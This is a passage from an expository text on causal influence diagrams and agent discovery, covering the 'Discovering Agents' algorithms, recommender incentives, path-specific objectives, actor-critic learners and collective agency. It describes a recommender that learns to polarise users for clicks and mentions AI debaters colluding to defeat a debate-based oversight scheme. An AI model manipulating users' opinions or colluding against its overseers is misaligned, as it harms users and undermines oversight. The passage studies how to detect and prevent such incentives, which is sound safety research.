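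The algorithms can still find a decision when some of these assumptions fail. According to *Discovering Agents*, they will find it if the list of variables includes the utility or something on the path to it, that variable matters enough to shape the policy, and the experimenter can change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. But under these weaker conditions, the algorithms may also report decisions that aren't there.

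The paper treats the first assumption as the most restrictive and gives two examples in which it fails.

### A human and a robot with the same utility

The first example is an assistance game, a model of a robot that tries to help a human without knowing her preferences. The human knows her preferences and makes two decisions. The robot also makes two, after seeing what she does. All four decisions affect one utility, which the human and the robot share.

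When the experimenter changes how the utility works, both the human and the robot adapt, so terminal arrows correctly run from the utility's mechanism to all four decision rules. But because these arrows connect all the decisions, the algorithm assigns all four decisions to one agent.

The mistake can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the owner and the robot each choose a room to tidy without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both choose the hallway, 1 if both choose the kitchen, and 0 if they choose different rooms. A single agent in control of both would choose the hallway, so the merged diagram rules out the kitchen. But two agents could both choose the kitchen, because neither would gain by switching to the hallway alone.

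The paper suggests that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the two. If an agent remembers enough of what it knew and did, its decision rules don't depend on each other in a circle, so the analyst can work them out one at a time. In the assistance game the rules do form a circle, because the robot's best rule depends on what the human's actions reveal about her preferences, and her best rule depends on how the robot will interpret those actions. Treating any such circle as a sign of separate agents would split the human from the robot, but it might also split a single forgetful agent, whose rules can form a circle too. The paper leaves fixing this problem to future work.

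### An agent whose decision doesn't affect its own utility

In the other example, one agent's decision affects only the other agent's utility. Suppose a baker chooses between good and bad flour, which cost the same. A customer decides whether to order a loaf without tasting it. The customer gets 1 from a good loaf, −1 from a bad one and 0 from not ordering. The baker gets 1 if the customer orders.

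The baker's choice of flour on a given day can't affect that day's order, so no directed path runs from the baker's decision to the baker's utility. When the experimenter fixes the customer's rule, the baker does equally well with either flour, and so follows a fixed preference and never responds to anything. The algorithm identifies the customer as an agent but labels the flour and the baker's income as chance nodes.

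A real baker might know that customers learn. A baker whose rule was always to use good flour would get an order every day and earn 1, while one who always used bad flour would soon earn nothing. The mechanised graph includes this effect through an arrow from the baker's rule to the customer's rule, which determines the order and so the baker's income. But the baker can't exploit it under the second and third assumptions, because each agent chooses its best rule while all the other rules stay fixed.

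As in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether an agent considers what its action causes or what its decision rule causes. Training that compared whole policies and gave customers time to react to each would teach the baker to use good flour. *Discovering Agents* leaves open which agents learn to use this kind of influence and how to extend the algorithm to find them. If good flour cost more, the flour would affect the baker's income directly, and the existing algorithm would find the baker.

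### What the experiments would cost

Even the mouse example requires many tests. Suppose the experimenter uses only deterministic mechanisms. D, X and U have two values each. X can depend on D in four ways (always left, always right, the same side or the opposite side), and U can depend on X in four ways. To rule out an arrow into the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter has to check 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 settings of the other five variables. The total for all six variables is 640, not counting the tests for terminal arrows.

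An experimenter who assumes that a single trial can't change a learned rule can skip many of these. Measuring the mouse's rule then takes only 16 rounds of learning, one for each combination of ice and cheese mechanisms. This is manageable for a simulated mouse, but for an AI system that takes weeks to train, it could mean 16 long training runs.

The number of checks also grows quickly with the size of the diagram. A diagram with ten object-level variables has 20 variables, counting their mechanisms, and 380 ordered pairs. If each variable had only two possible values, there would be 2^18 = 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables to check for each pair. Mechanisms usually have many more than two possible values. For example, a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents can depend on them in 256 ways, even without randomness.

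According to a footnote in the paper, leave-one-out discovery isn't necessarily the most efficient method. Standard algorithms could find the object-level arrows with fewer experiments because those arrows can't form cycles, and other methods exist for the mechanisms, where cycles are possible. Faster methods usually need stronger assumptions.

Random variation is another problem. The theorems assume that the experimenter knows the exact probabilities produced by every intervention, but a real experimenter has to estimate them from a limited number of trials. Suppose there is no arrow between two variables, but each comparison has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly showing a difference. A hundred comparisons would produce about five false alarms, and one is enough for the algorithm to draw the arrow. A stricter standard would reduce the false alarms but require more trials for each comparison.

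### Slow learners and partial agents

The formal model has no learning process. As soon as a mechanism changes, every agent has the best policy for the new situation. In practice, the experimenter has to decide how long to wait after a change, and the answer can depend on how the agent learns.

Suppose the mouse has tried each direction 1,000 times, with 700 successes on the right and 300 on the left. It always chooses the direction with the higher average success rate over its whole life. The experimenter then lowers q to 0.1, so going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. After another 9,000 trials, the mouse's average for going right is about (700 + 2,700) / 10,000 = 0.34. This is still above its average of 0.30 for going left, so it keeps going right, although going left would now succeed 70 per cent of the time.

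An experimenter who stopped there would miss the arrow from the cheese's mechanism, which a more extreme change would reveal. If the ice were gone and the cheese were always on the left, going right would never succeed, and the mouse's average for it would fall below 0.30 after 1,334 trials. A conclusion of "no agent" therefore holds only for the changes the experimenter tried and the time the system had to respond.

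The verdict is also all or nothing. A single response in a single setting makes a variable a decision, so a mouse that adapts only to extreme changes counts as an agent just as much as one that adapts to every change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score. It compares a prediction that treats every action as equally likely with one that assumes the system pursues a particular goal with some level of competence. The score is how much the second prediction improves on the first in the average log probability it gives to the actions the system actually takes.

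In their version of the example, the mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, and the later one criticises the earlier. Its appendix describes the discovery algorithm as "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". It also objects that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that has them. The repeated-trials interpretation partly answers this objection, because under it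 a mechanism is whatever stays the same from one trial to the next.

The score is easier to apply, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small grid world and published their code. But it can be the same for a habit as for a goal, a problem their experiments were designed to avoid. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that goes right out of habit gets the same 0.69 as one that follows the cheese. Moving the cheese would show the difference. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score reflects only the conditions under which it was measured, and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might help to separate true goals from accidental ones.

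### Does anyone need to run the experiment?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation of the three algorithms or applied them to a trained AI system. Recent work has developed the theory or taken a different approach.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use mechanised models to work out when a group of agents can count as a single agent. They call a variable an agent, relative to a given utility function, if its mechanism always responds as a rational agent with that utility would. Even the rock is an agent if its utility is constant, because any response is then optimal. To exclude such cases, they define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which brings back the requirement that an agent adapt.

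They also stop drawing utilities as nodes. Suppose one agent wants there to be as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utility nodes would be logically linked, since both utilities are functions of the number of bicycles. This would make leave-one-out discovery awkward, because the experimenter couldn't change one utility while holding the other fixed.

Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* looks for agents in recorded data without intervening. His program groups variables that carry information about each other, then checks whether each group has a boundary of inputs and outputs that accounts for nearly all the dependence between its inside and the rest of the world. In tests on simulated controllers, it also merged agents. Controllers that shared resources quickly became one agent, as did solar panels that responded to sunlight in the same way.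 Zarncke considers intervention a promising way to establish the causal structure but left it outside the scope of his work. He writes that his method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

In response to doubts about practicality, Everitt agrees that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, but says that automatic discovery was never the purpose of causal influence diagrams. He sees the work's main value as conceptual. If someone could in principle run the experiment, the claim that a system is an agent has a definite meaning, even if nobody ever runs it. *Discovering Agents* treats the experiments both as tests of real systems and as thought experiments for settling which diagram is correct.

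A thought experiment on the cleaning robot takes only a few minutes. The robot's policy responds to the reward program, but it wouldn't if the robot's actions had no effect on the floor, so the arrow from the reward's mechanism is terminal. If the image no longer affected the reward, the robot would stop responding to changes in the camera, so the image is only a means. These answers produce the same labels as the original diagram, but they come from the modeller's understanding of how the robot learns. A mistake in that understanding would lead to a mistake in the diagram, which only a real experiment could correct.

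## One diagram that fits two different recommender systems

A published diagram of a content recommender fits both a system that gains nothing from changing its users' opinions and one that learned to polarise its users because polarised users click more. The diagram has no obvious mistake in its variables or arrows. The two systems differ only in how their designers obtained one equation, and an influence diagram doesn't show where its equations come from.

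### A recommender that ignores changes of opinion

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues discuss an algorithm that chooses a series of posts for a user. Its designers want it to match people's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising posts to make people click more predictably.

Suppose the algorithm chooses between a series of neutral posts and a series of polarising ones, and that all users start with the same opinion. They click on a neutral post with probability 0.5. They click on a polarising post with probability 0.3 at first, but a few such posts change their opinion and raise the probability to 0.7. Over a long series, polarising posts therefore get about 0.7 clicks each.

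If the reward is the number of actual clicks, a path runs from the decision D through the user's later opinion H₂ to the utility U. The algorithm chooses polarising posts because they give a click rate of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for neutral posts. If it showed polarising posts but the user held the opinion they would have had after seeing neutral ones, the click rate would be only 0.3. The algorithm therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

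Everitt and colleagues propose to reward the algorithm for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Their diagram has a node H₁ for the user's original opinion and a node M for the model. The algorithm observes M, and the predicted clicks U depend on M and the chosen posts D. The user's later opinion H₂ depends on H₁ and D. No arrow leaves H₂, so no path runs from D through H₂ to U, and the path criterion rules out an incentive to change the user's opinion. The posts may still change it as a side effect.

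### Two ways to predict clicks

The designers could estimate the click rates by showing one post to each of many new users. The resulting "fresh-user" model would predict 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.3 for polarising ones. They could also fit a model to the company's log of past clicks. If almost everyone in the log who saw a polarising post had already seen many others, this "log-based" model would predict about 0.7 for polarising posts.

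| Click model | Prediction for neutral posts | Prediction for polarising posts | Posts selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-user | 0.5 | 0.3 | Neutral |
| Log-based | 0.5 | 0.7 | Polarising |

Both systems calculate predicted clicks from M and D alone, so they have the same influence diagram. The formal incentive test can't distinguish them either, because H₂ doesn't appear in either equation for U, so changing it never affects the predicted clicks. The theorem behind the path criterion holds for both systems, but the log-based one still polarises its users because polarised users click more.

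The result depends on what is in the log. If a share f of the logged views of polarising posts came from people whose opinions had already changed, the predicted click rate for these posts is 0.3 + 0.4f, which is higher than the rate for neutral posts when f is more than one half. If nobody in the log saw more than one polarising post, the predictions would be the same as those of the fresh-user model.

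Everitt and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that the prediction must be about the original user and must not include the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training a model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually, which is what the fresh-user model does. But this warning appears only in their text, not in the diagram. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-wrote, objects that a reader who has only the diagram can't tell which system it describes, and adds that fitting such models to past user data is common in practice.

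### The mechanised graphs

The difference appears when the diagram includes mechanism variables, which represent the equations themselves. In both systems, H̃₂ describes how posts change opinions, Ũ describes how the predicted clicks depend on the posts and the user model, and D̃ is the recommendation policy.

In the fresh-user system, the only arrow between mechanisms runs from Ũ to D̃. Different predictions would lead to a different policy, but the predictions don't depend on what a series of posts does to people.

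The log-based system has a second arrow, from H̃₂ to Ũ. If polarising posts stopped changing opinions, people would click on them with probability 0.3 however many they saw. A model fitted to a new log would predict 0.3, and the policy trained on it would select neutral posts. The graph therefore contains the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃. If the system's own recommendations filled the log, there would also be an arrow from D̃ back to Ũ, because the policy would determine how many of the logged users had already changed their opinions.

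*Discovering Agents* interprets the path from H̃₂ to D̃ as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way, since its policy adapts to how its posts affect them. This adaptation happens when the designers refit the click model and retrain the policy, so the claim about goals applies to the recommender together with its training process. The trained system alone can fairly be described as not trying to change anyone. Given a user whose opinion never changes, it would go on selecting polarising posts and predicting 0.7 clicks while the user clicked at a rate of 0.3. A designer who wants to avoid polarising users has a reason to worry whether the goal is attributed to the trained system or to the system together with its training process.

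### When the diagram can be trusted

*Discovering Agents* concludes from this example that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. The log-based system fails this condition because an arrow runs from H̃₂ to Ũ. An influence diagram cannot show that arrow, just as it cannot show the wire to the lamp in the mouse example.

The paper describes the condition as reasonable in many cases, given the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. It leaves open whether incentive analysis could be extended to cases where they aren't.

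The condition can also fail for harmless reasons. Suppose users start with different opinions and M is a questionnaire that sometimes records them incorrectly. The best prediction for someone with a given questionnaire result then depends on how common each opinion is, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of H₁ to Ũ, even in the fresh-user system. This arrow has nothing to do with changing anyone's opinion, so a modeller who finds an incoming arrow has to work out what it means before deciding that the diagram's conclusion is wrong.

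To check the condition, the modeller asks of each variable other than the decision whether its equation would change if another mechanism changed. The recommender has four such variables, each with four other mechanisms that might affect it, so there are 16 possible arrows. Most are easy to dismiss. Only the equations fitted to data need attention, and for those the modeller asks which mechanisms produced the data.

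The direct test for an arrow from H̃₂ to Ũ is to change how posts affect opinions, keep everything else the same, collect a new log and refit the click model. With real people, a company could more easily refit the model using only the first post each user saw. If the prediction for polarising posts dropped from 0.7 to 0.3, the original model must have included the effect of earlier posts.

Either test can miss the problem if the log covers too few kinds of post. If the policy that produced the log always selected neutral posts, the log would contain no polarising ones, so changing their effect on people would not change the fitted model.

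### Leventov's drawing

Roman Leventov, a critic of *Discovering Agents*, thinks the original diagram already mixes the two kinds of variable. The user model M summarises how a person tends to respond, so he treats it as the mechanism of H₁. He also argues that when a modeller can learn about a mechanism only by watching events, the node stands for someone's belief about the mechanism, so the arrow should run from the events to the belief. In his drawing, a statistical procedure derives M from how users react and what they click on. M and the click predictor Ũ influence each other, because the system learns them together.

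Leventov also describes a version in which the click predictor is a fixed formula that takes the user's preferences from M. No arrow would then enter Ũ, so a change in how people react to posts need not change the formula.

The objection still applies to this version, because the problem has moved to the user model, M. Suppose the fixed formula uses the click rate that M lists for each type of post. If the system learned M from the log, M lists 0.7 for polarising posts, and the algorithm selects them. If posts stopped changing opinions, a newly learned M would list 0.3, and the algorithm would select neutral posts. In the notation of *Discovering Agents*, the arrow from H̃₂ now goes to the mechanism of M instead of to Ũ, and the condition still fails.

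The two drawings also treat time differently. A mechanised graph compresses many rounds into one, as in the bandit example. In a graph drawn round by round, a user's reaction on Monday can affect the model the system uses on Tuesday, much as Leventov draws it. His redrawing therefore doesn't change the conclusion that the diagram leaves out how the system learned its model, but it shows that a modeller who checks only the utility's equation could overlook the problem.

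### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the safe reading precise. It calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The paper's method trains an agent to maximise only the effect on utility that doesn't pass through the delicate part.

*Incentives from a causal perspective* explains path-specific objectives using two imagined copies of the agent's decision, one that affects only the variable in question and one that affects everything else. The objective fixes the first copy at a default action, so the agent can optimise only the second.

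For the recommender, let neutral posts be the default action. Switching to polarising posts has two effects on the actual click rate:

- With the user's opinion held at its default, the rate changes from 0.5 to 0.3, an effect of −0.2.
- The change of opinion then raises it from 0.3 to 0.7, an effect of +0.4.

An ordinary objective includes both effects, which total +0.2, so the system selects polarising posts. A path-specific objective includes only the −0.2, so the system selects neutral ones. The second system maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), where a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action and Z(ā) is the opinion that would follow the default. The log-based model in effect uses Z(a), the opinion that follows the polarising posts, so it makes the same choice as a system rewarded for actual clicks.

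Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate Z(ā). Designers can simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the delicate variable normally develops, or hold the variable at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the 2021 recommender as an example of the last method.

The system's choice can depend on the default policy. Suppose changed users still click on neutral posts with probability 0.5, and the designers choose a default policy that always shows polarising posts. The simulated user has then already changed, so polarising posts score 0.7 and the system selects them. If posts stopped changing opinions, the simulated user would stay the same, polarising posts would score only 0.3, and the system would choose neutral posts instead. So a path from H̃₂ to the policy can exist even though the system gains nothing by changing opinions itself.

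An agent with a path-specific objective can still react to changes in the delicate variable. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by the long route and 10 by the short one, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its actions as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short route.

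### What the method requires

Removing the incentive protects the delicate variable only if side effects on it are usually harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Suppose people with their original opinions clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.6. The path-specific objective would then select those posts because people liked them, and the posts would still change people's opinions.

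The same problem appeared in a recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues took from earlier work. Its users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and those who click become more likely to return. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. All three versions of the method changed preferences less than ordinary training did, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

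The effect can also be hard to measure. For a single step, an experiment with fresh users is enough. Over several steps, a post might make someone visit more often, and frequent visits might affect clicks both directly and by changing the person's opinions. Calculating the effect then requires treating the same person as visiting more often for the direct effect but as often as before for the effect on opinions, and no experiment can create both conditions at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation or further assumptions can make the calculation possible.

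Designers must also be able to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is hard when it is a belief, and they need a causal graph that includes the right variables. They have to decide which of those variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If they protected users' opinions but not their sleep, the system could still gain by keeping people up at night.

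## Whether an actor and its critic are one agent or two

An incentive can disappear from a diagram when the modeller treats one part of a learning system as the agent and another part as its environment. According to *Discovering Agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano privately raised an example of this in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. His example was the actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning.

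An actor-critic learner has two parts that train together. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the reward as its objective, yet the system as a whole learns to get reward.

### A diagram without the incentive

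In the simplest version, the actor makes a single choice A, which affects a state S, and S determines the reward R. The critic outputs Q, a list of predicted rewards, one for each action. Y is the prediction for the action the actor takes, and the critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction equals the reward. The arrows are A → S → R → W, A → Y and Q → Y → W.

Suppose a modeller decides that the actor merely follows advice, and so draws the critic as the only agent. Q is then the decision, W is the utility and A is a chance node. The only directed path from Q to W is Q → Y → W, which doesn't include S or R, so the path criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on either. That conclusion is wrong in practice, because the system does try to influence both.

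The modeller could add an arrow from Q to A, since the actor responds to the critic. This creates a path through S and R, but it gives the critic the wrong incentive. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. Even with the best predictions, the critic's average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second. A critic that took the actor's response into account would give the second action a falsely low rating to steer the actor towards the first, whose reward is more predictable. Ordinary actor-critic training doesn't teach the critic to do this, because it adjusts the critic's predictions while taking the actor's choice as given.

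### Swapping the rewards

Suppose the cleaning robot is an actor-critic learner that can either brush or mop. On a tiled floor, brushing succeeds with probability 0.2 and mopping with probability 0.9. A clean floor gives a reward of 1 and a dirty one gives 0. The owner then lays a carpet, which swaps the two probabilities.

| Floor | Critic | Predictions for brushing and mopping | Actor's choice | Expected reward |
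|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Has learned | 0.2 and 0.9 | Mop | 0.9 |
| Carpet | Learns again | 0.9 and 0.2 | Brush | 0.9 |
| Carpet | Stays fixed | 0.2 and 0.9 | Mop | 0.2 |

The critic adapts to the carpet, but the actor changes its choice only if the critic is free to change its predictions. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows from S̃ to Q̃ and from Q̃ to Ã, but not from S̃ to Ã. The discovery algorithms find two agents: an actor whose utility is Y and a critic whose utility is W.

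This is the correct diagram, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent, so it doesn't apply here. *Discovering Agents* calls for a multi-agent definition, which would have to capture the actor and critic's joint influence on S and R. It also offers a coarser diagram, A → S → R, with a single agent whose utility is the reward. Here S and R both lie on the path from decision to utility, so the expected incentives reappear.

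The paper describes the coarser diagram as accurate too, but doesn't prove that it is. It leaves the general question of how to remove variables from such diagrams to future work, and says that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms discover agents. Its lead author, Kenton, later wrote in an online discussion that he had no results on this, but expected that coarser variables wouldn't change whether a system contained any agency at all.

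### Translating one diagram into another

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing proof in a paper that appeared at a conference on causal learning in April 2026. They count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Many philosophers have set stricter conditions, such as shared intentions or members who think about one another. The behavioural test suits the actor and critic better because it has no such requirements.

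To decide whether a one-agent model describes the same system as a more detailed one, they use causal abstraction. A coarser causal model is an abstraction of a finer one if it gives the same answers about interventions, under a stated translation between them. Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to models with mechanism variables. Their translation has three parts:

- A variable alignment assigns a group of detailed variables to each coarse variable. The groups can't overlap, but some detailed variables may belong to none.
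- Value mappings, written τ, convert the values of the detailed object-level variables into values of the coarse ones.
- Intervention mappings, written ω, convert settings of the detailed mechanisms into settings of the coarse ones. They may leave some settings untranslated.

To test the translation, we intervene on the detailed mechanisms, let the agents respond, and convert the outcome with τ. We then convert the intervention with ω, apply it to the coarse model, and let that model's agents respond. The coarse model is a "mechanised abstraction" if the two procedures give the same probabilities for every intervention that has a translation, including no intervention at all. If the agents have several equilibria, both models must produce the same set of them. The abstraction is "strong" if, in addition, every setting of a coarse mechanism corresponds to some setting of the detailed ones.

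Many translations fail this test. Suppose a coarse model of the robot merges "brush" and "mop" into one action, "clean". Forcing the robot to brush and forcing it to mop both become "clean", so the coarse model can give only one probability that a tiled floor ends up clean. The detailed model gives 0.2 for one action and 0.9 for the other.

### The proof for the actor and critic

The variables A, S and R keep their original values and mechanisms in the one-agent model of the robot. The translation drops the critic, its score and the prediction Y. Most of the proof consists of substituting the critic's equation into the actor's.

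Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that the floor is clean after brushing and mopping, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward when the floor is dirty and clean. The critic's predictions are

Q(brush) = s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ and Q(mop) = s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀.

The actor mops if Q(mop) is at least as large as Q(brush). Replacing the two predictions with their formulas gives a rule that depends only on the floor and the reward. This is the decision rule of the one-agent model, so the chosen action is the same in both models for every setting of the four probabilities. The formulas are also the true expected rewards of the two actions, so the single agent always chooses an action with the highest expected reward. The abstraction is strong because the remaining mechanisms can take all the same values in both models.

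The coarse, one-agent model is valid only for interventions it can represent. It leaves out the critic, so it predicts that the robot will brush the carpet and average 0.9 even if an engineer has stopped the critic from learning. In that case the robot mops and averages 0.2. An engineer who plans to alter the critic therefore needs the two-agent diagram.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts the reward accurately for both actions, although its score depends only on the action taken. Suppose that, on the carpet, the critic predicts a reward of 0.1 for brushing and 0.2 for mopping. The actor chooses mopping, which earns 0.2 on average, as predicted. Neither part could do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the robot never learns that brushing would earn 0.9. The equations of Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by making every prediction correct. A real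 learner has to try the action with the lower predicted reward often enough to correct its mistakes. Otherwise it may not behave like a single agent that maximises reward.

Abstraction also works better than the discovery algorithm in the example of the owner and robot who each choose a room to tidy. In the two-agent model, they can settle on either the hallway or the kitchen, which is the less valuable room. The merged model fails the test because it allows only the hallway.

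Jørgensen and colleagues show that this verdict depends on how the agents reason. Under "first mover rationality", an agent chooses as if the others will see its choice and respond to it. The owner would then pick the hallway, expecting the robot to follow, and the robot would pick it too, expecting the owner to follow. A one-agent model would be a valid abstraction, provided that the two have accurate beliefs about each other and break ties the same way. Otherwise, if both rooms were worth 2, the owner might pick one and the robot the other.

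### Ruling out a collective agent

A safety analyst may want to know that a group of components does not form an agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. If the coarse model is a strong abstraction, and every detailed mechanism behind a coarse variable is independent of the other mechanisms, then that variable is not a non-trivial agent (one whose behaviour changes with its circumstances). The proof traces a change in the coarse model down to the detailed one. None of the detailed mechanisms behind the variable responds to the change, so the coarse variable can't respond either.

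The result also requires that the translation never merge different values of the variables that the supposed agent observes. Suppose a robot has a fixed program that makes it mop tiles and brush wood, and that one home has only tiles and another has only wood. A coarse model that records both as "hard floor" would show the robot mopping hard floors in one home and brushing them in the other. The robot's decision rule would seem to adapt to the home, although its program never changed.

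Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded. But the present theorem doesn't apply to debaters that adapt to each other or to the judge, because their mechanisms aren't independent, so it can't show whether they collude. Jørgensen and colleagues call the theorem a first example and want a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

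### Five countries and a thousand voters

Their simulation asks how well a model with a few collective agents can stand in for one with many individuals. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries, with populations from 99 to 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the citizen's own country's pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. They represent the benefit of polluting, how fast that benefit tails off, and the harm from global pollution.

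In the detailed model, the pollution levels come from an equilibrium among the citizens. In the coarse model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, using national values A, B and D. Setting the derivative of this utility to zero gives the country's best response:

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

The interventions are taxes or campaigns that lower citizens' benefits from pollution by differing amounts. To connect the two models, Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated each country's δ from how its pollution changed when only foreigners' preferences changed. They assumed that the interventions do not change δ. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to turn the 1,000 changes in preference into five values of α, and tested it on another 500 sets.

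They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make truthful reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level that maximizes their total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, it adopts the level preferred by one randomly chosen citizen.

The table gives the mean absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without the interventions.

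| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

At the average parameter values, total pollution before any intervention is about 8.3 units, so an error of 0.062 is less than 1 per cent of the total.

Under VCG, each country is provably a collective agent, because its citizens' utilities add up to a national utility of exactly the assumed form. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation. No such formula is available for median voting, so its low error is more informative. It suggests that a country can behave much like a single agent even if its voting rule doesn't maximise its citizens' total utility.

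Under the random dictator rule, once the lottery has picked five dictators, each country follows one person's utility and the best-response equation fits perfectly. But a new draw can give the country a different utility, and the network has to predict a single value of α without knowing who was picked. Even the baseline, which uses the average outcome of many draws, has an error of 4.645. A country model with a random α might match the probabilities of the different outcomes, which is what the formal definition requires. So the simulation shows that no single, stable national goal predicts these countries well, though each country may still act on a goal on any particular occasion.

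### How much the translation can hide

A low percentage error is weaker evidence of collective agency than it seems. Rearranging the best-response equation gives α = 2(q + δQ), so for any five pollution levels there are five values of α that reproduce them exactly. Even if a country polluted more whenever its citizens came to want less pollution, the coarse model could match this by raising α, as long as the network could learn the pattern. The network also takes the changes in every country as input, so it can adjust one country's goal in response to another country's taxes.

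The error therefore depends on how predictable the outcomes are as well as on how much the countries resemble agents. A stricter test would require each country's α to depend only on its own citizens. It could then set one country's pollution from outside and check whether the other countries respond as their estimated goals imply.

Researchers who use causal abstraction to interpret neural networks face a more general version of this problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that every neural network implements every algorithm, under minimal conditions, if there are no limits on the translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tests this in practice and finds that sufficiently complex translations can match an algorithm to a network that can't do the task. Possible remedies include allowing only simple or natural translations,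 but it is hard to say in general what makes a translation natural.

Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no restrictions on intervention mappings, because they think any further limits should depend on the application. With so few restrictions, an analyst who used a powerful neural network to search for a mapping could find a collective goal in a large group of AI agents where none existed. The actor-critic proof avoids this problem because its mapping leaves every remaining variable and mechanism unchanged, but nobody has such an obvious mapping for a large group.

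### From voters to AI agents

Jørgensen and colleagues call their simulation a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. They specified every citizen's utility and the voting rules themselves, and their voters never talk. By contrast, the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 language-model agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful solutions. An analyst of that group would have to work out each agent's goal, and which messages changed that goal, before looking for a group goal.

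According to *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026), natural language is the main way such groups coordinate. A message can propose a plan, divide up the work or change what another agent believes, but the voting model has no variable for any of these. The simulation also assumes that the agents have already reached an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't capture the cycles that agents may instead fall into when they learn at the same time. With such cycles, a group could look like a single agent at one stage of training but not at another.

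Experiments on language models can test some of what the simulation leaves out. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of language-model agents play a guessing game with no direct communication and very little feedback. He used information theory to measure whether the agents' behaviour fitted together in ways that their individual behaviour didn't explain. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between agents. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary and served the group's objective.

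In Riedl's experiment, changing the prompt turned a collection of agents into a more integrated group, so a conclusion about whether agents form a group under one set of prompts may not hold under another. His test also measures something different from collective agency as Jørgensen and colleagues define it. The experimenter set the group's task, and coordination on it doesn't show which goal the group would pursue if its circumstances changed. Before drawing the group as one decision node with one utility, a modeller would have to change the consequences of its joint actions and see whether the group adapted.

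## How the choice of variables decides what counts as an agent

An actor and its critic are two agents in a detailed diagram and one agent in a coarser one. The same variable can also be labelled a decision in one accurate diagram and a utility in another, depending on which other variables the modeller includes.

*Discovering Agents* explains that if a diagram omits the real utility but includes the variables that directly affect it, the discovery algorithms label those variables as utilities. Similarly, if the diagram omits the real decision but includes the variables that the decision directly affects, the algorithms label those variables as decisions.

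### Three diagrams of a thermometer

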